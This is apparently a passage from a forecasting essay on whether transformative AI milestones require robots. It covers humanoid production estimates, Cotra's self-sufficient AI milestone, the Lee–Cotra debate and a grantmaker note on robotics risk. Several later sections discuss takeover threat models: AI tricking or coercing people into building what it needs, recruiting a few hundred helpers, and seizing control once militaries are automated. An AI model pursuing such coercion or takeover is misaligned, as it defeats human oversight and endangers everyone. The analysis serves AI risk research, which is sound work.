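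Production of humanoid robots is still small. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025. They thought that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

Factory construction time and the supply of precision reducers both limit robot production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West. Precision reducers are the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current world output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

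If 10 million humanoid robots were made each year, and each did the work of four people by running day and night, a year's production would replace 40 million workers, or about 1 per cent of the world's workforce. Humanoids could therefore contribute little to world growth in the first few years, although Binder's economy would also use robot arms and self-driving machinery, and would put them where they added most to production. Denain and Rivière's estimates are also cautious for Binder's scenario, because they assumed that people would run the expansion and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots.

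### Objections to very fast growth

Erdil accepts that automation could eventually cause explosive economic growth, but he expects it to come later and in a different order. In 2025 his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. He expected AI to lose much of its advantage in speed and cost as it moved on to tasks that evolution has equipped people to do well. He also doubted that AI could improve itself rapidly through software research alone, because researchers need computing power and real-world data as well as ideas.

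Erdil's date may prove much too late. By August 2026, as Binder observed, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But Erdil's view of the order of events does not depend on the date. He thought growth would accelerate substantially only after AI had automated much of the economy, when people could reinvest the proceeds in chips and other capital. If he was right, automating only AI research would not be enough, although Cotra had come to think in 2022 that it might be.

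Other objections concern materials. Binder calculated that building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. One reader of his series suspected that advanced chip factories, which are complex and slow to build, would hold everything else back. Binder thought this unlikely because chips are a small part of the capital required, but he had not investigated it in detail.

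Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that these forecasts implicitly assume machines will never fully replace labour, which is a claim about technology. He may be right, but then his own result also depends on a claim about technology.

Someone who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related criticism. They wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Governments might forbid it, or people might prefer to consume more and build less. Binder thinks competition would make restraint hard to maintain, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

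The criticism weakens the case for calling such AI transformative less, because Cotra's condition about profitable use sets aside bans and reluctance. For her purposes, Binder needs to show only that the growth would be possible and profitable, and he makes a good case for both if AI can control machines as well as people do. Timing is a harder problem, because Binder's first doubling takes slightly longer than the four years Cotra allowed, even if designing the robots causes no delay.

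## Milestones that do require robots

AI could meet Karnofsky's definition, and perhaps Cotra's, while people still did much of the world's physical work. Two other standards don't allow for that, so they require robots. For a 2023 essay contest, Open Philanthropy asked how likely it was that AI would soon be able to do nearly all valuable tasks. In 2026, Cotra asked when AI could carry on without any people.

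### Nearly all valuable tasks

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays that might change the views of Open Philanthropy's staff. It asked entrants for the probability that someone would develop AGI by the start of 2043. It defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly the cost of human workers, or less.

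This definition isn't limited to cognitive tasks, so it includes roofing, nursing and plumbing. A robot that mends roofs at ten times a roofer's wage would not meet its cost condition. Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test had a similar cost condition, but a system could pass that test by doing work that earned just over half of the world's wages. A system that did little manual work would fall far short of the "nearly all" that this definition requires.

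Entrants did not have to use this definition. In a footnote to the rules, Open Philanthropy (2023) explained that its real interest was the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity's existence, and it welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA instead. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) described the contest as being about the timeline to transformative AI, although the question had been about AGI. The terms were close enough for the organisation's purposes, but the difference matters when estimating a date, because only AGI as the contest defined it clearly required robots.

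### Ten steps to a probability of 0.4 per cent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took the contest's definition literally. As they read it, AI would have to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. They called this "transformative AGI" and stressed that it was a much higher standard than massive progress in AI, or even than a superhuman AGI that was expensive to run. They listed ten conditions that would have to be met by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met. The last column below gives the running product of these probabilities.

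| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
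| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent, so even their lowest estimate was about 25 times the paper's.

Robots contribute little to the gap, and running costs reduce the estimate far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who thought robots unnecessary could set that step to 100 per cent, which would raise the estimate only to 0.67 per cent.

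The usual objection is to how the probabilities are multiplied. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, but the second number is hard to estimate because it means imagining a world in which A has already happened. If AI could already learn nearly any task faster than a person and cost less than $25 an hour to run, it could help design robots and write the software to control them, so the chance of getting cheap robots would probably be well above 60 per cent. When the same progress drives several steps, treating them as independent can cause a large error. Five independent steps at 60 per cent each have an 8 per cent chance of all succeeding, but if the five always succeed or fail together, the chance is 60 per cent.

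Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this and adjusted some of their estimates. For example, they assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's does. They had a weaker answer to the related complaint that their list contains five kinds of bad luck and no good luck. One critic added three favourable surprises and gave each a 5 per cent chance: an international race, a boom in investment, and an expensive AGI good enough at science to supply the missing breakthroughs. That raised the total to more than 14 per cent. One of the two authors agreed that counting such scenarios was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

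The expensive AGI scientist matters most for robots. Christiano thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and on that view AI would help invent the robots that the contest's definition requires. One of the authors doubted it would be so quick, because AI has to learn many physical tasks by practising in the real world. Either he or his co-author pointed out that self-driving software had learned more slowly than teenagers do, despite enormous investment. Simulated roads are imperfect, so companies have to send out fleets to drive millions of miles.

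The essay was not among the six winners the judges chose from 135 submissions. This is weak evidence of what the judges thought about robots, since Schukraft warned that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

### AI that could outlast humanity

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that requires robots by definition. She published it in January, after moving from Coefficient Giving to METR, so it is her own proposal, not the grantmaker's. Some commentators were then arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. Cotra disagreed, but found the term too vague to be worth debating.

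Her alternative is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it. The population is self-sufficient if the systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human dropped dead.

At first, robots would mostly maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them, and replace whatever wore out. The AI systems might make their first extra copies by shrinking their software to fit more of it on the same hardware. Once they could shrink it no further, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to dig very pure quartz out of specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new buildings to hold the chips and new power stations to run them. To keep growing after that, the systems would need substitutes for materials that ran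 short, and would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

Cotra's milestone also depends on what people have built. If an AI system could run a power plant through robots, but people had kept running it themselves, the robots would not be there when the people died. Her 2020 definition, by contrast, did not depend on whether people had put the software to use.

Cotra considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on deployment. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate, with regulation and habit delaying them by no more than a couple of years. If someone expects a longer delay, she wants the milestone to show that they disagree about the future. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

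Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AI systems killed everyone while they still needed people to do physical work, the power would eventually fail and they would stop too. To survive, they would have to become self-sufficient first. But Cotra doesn't think safety measures can wait until AI systems are self-sufficient, because they might trick or coerce people into building what they needed, and they could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical jobs for them.

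In October 2025, Wiblin interviewed Ajeya Cotra about the likely order of events (*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, 2026). She expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote task to arrive in the early 2030s. Such systems could then use human labour to build robots. Within another year or two, they could run chip factories, make repairs and gather raw materials without people. Even on this fast schedule, an AI that surpasses Cotra's remote worker comes before a self-sufficient one.

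### Six milestones, three of them physical

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided progress toward full automation into stages based on H, the share of output an industry would lose without its people, and M, the share it would lose without its machines.

| Stage | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | H is below 100% | Machines alone can produce something, however little |
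| Parity | H is below M | Losing the people would do less damage than losing the machines |
| Supremacy | H is below zero | Output would rise if the people left |

H and M need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machinery, but they would fall by 100 per cent without people, since tractors cannot farm by themselves. Farming has therefore not reached even adequacy, despite its machinery.

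Cotra applied the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. AI research means designing and training better models. The test would be whether AI agents could still make progress if everyone who does that work stopped. The agents would not need bodies, because other people would still keep the infrastructure running. AI production, the only one of the two that requires robots, covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI.

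She thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, though she would not have been completely shocked to learn that it already had. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which puts supremacy in research at around 2031. She expected the resulting systems to need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and mining. How fast production then passed through the same three stages would depend mainly on how quickly people and machines could install AI and manufacture enough robots for it to control.

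Adequacy in production is slightly easier to reach than self-sufficiency. Machines that made a few chips a year without help would be adequate, but if their existing chips wore out faster than that, the AI population would shrink and they would not be self-sufficient. Supremacy is far beyond both. Cotra wrote that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

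### Lee's doubts about the robots

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects all this to take much longer. When Asterisk brought the two together, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he could not name any hardware breakthrough that their spread had depended on.

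Lee doubted that current humanoid robots could handle objects well enough. The human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Cotra suspected that the robots' software was worse than their hardware, as she thought had been true of self-driving cars, though she acknowledged that roboticists disagreed. She wanted to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knew how. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted existing machines with bigger knobs.

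Lee also doubts that humanoid robots will soon be durable and cheap to repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Nobody will buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. Cotra did not answer this directly, but suggested that AI might bypass such robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought that could take decades, and neither had much evidence.

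They also disagreed about scale. Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee said he would for manufacturing, but he did not think anyone could predict reliability the same way.

Whether Cotra's forecast is feasible depends heavily on how many robots it requires. If manufacturers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimated, and doubled production every year, they would have made about 33 million by the start of 2036, when her ten-year forecast period ends. The total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. Her forecast therefore requires faster growth, a fairly small robot workforce, or a lot of machinery that isn't humanoid. Denain and Rivière also regard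 the recent trend as weak evidence, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. However, humanoids are scaling up faster than many products did at a similar stage.

Lee's last argument was that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, since automating those jobs is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but weaker for the many obscure suppliers further up the chain, as the interviewer, Clara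 Collier, pointed out. Cotra's answer for those suppliers was general-purpose robots, which brings the argument back to manual work and repair.

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the remainder, such as carrying parts to a robot or threading cable through a crawl space. That may be enough for economic growth. If people had to do only one task in a hundred, output could in principle grow a hundredfold before labour ran short, by the same reasoning that Binder applied to one task in 20. But AI that still needs people for 1 per cent of the work is not self-sufficient. Lee thought that AI might be able to run a whole society, by instructing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. So even if Lee is right about self-sufficient AI, transformative AI could arrive decades earlier.

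Cotra would like someone to count how many people the world's AI systems depend on and track the number as it falls. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. She thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, with robots doing the rest, whereas Lee thought it would take many more because mines and telephone poles are scattered around the world. The number matters for safety because a hostile AI could more easily coerce or recruit a few hundred people than a few million.

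### Robotics as a blind spot in AI safety

Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI team addressed the subject in a 2026 research note, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. The note is part of "Blind Spots", a series on areas of AI safety that the team thinks too few people have examined.

The team's main reason is that an AI system confined to computers has to do most physical harm through people, and the most dangerous acts require several people to cooperate. A robot army that maintained itself would not need their cooperation. Far less capable robots might be enough for a catastrophe if they could attack world leaders or run a biological laboratory unaided. The team also cites the industrial explosion and the contest between states that might follow from it.

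The team credits Cotra with the argument that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for "any durable AI takeover". She claimed only that AI needs self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, and said it might keep control of the world while still relying on human workers. The team itself mentions people who have come to believe that a chatbot is sentient and tried to carry out its wishes, and an AI system that can find people willing to help it has less need of robots.

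The team relies on work by Epoch AI for its account of what limits progress. Models for robotic manipulation appear to be short of data. A lack of chips is not holding them back, since the largest train on roughly 1 per cent of the computing power that leading models in other fields use. Developers of chatbots could start from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of how to grip, lift and repair things. The team thinks the shortage could ease quickly, because more robots at work would produce more data and better simulations would help. It may ease slowly at first, though, because customers will not buy many robots until the robots are useful.

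The team's questions for researchers include why the leading AI companies have been slow to work on robotics, and whether progress in self-driving cars or drones carries over to humanoids. The team also asks when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance, and whether people could deliberately keep AI systems dependent on humans. Other questions are how to monitor and shut down an AI that has a body, and which countries make components that no other country can. The team thinks good technical research on robots already exists, but that almost nobody is working out what it implies for the speed of AI progress or for catastrophic risk. It is offering to fund people who will.

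The note changes what Coefficient Giving wants to study and fund, but it does not revise Karnofsky's 2016 definition, and the team gives no sign of wanting to. The team wants to track robots because of the harm they could do and the growth they could bring, and those reasons would be just as strong if AI became transformative without robots.
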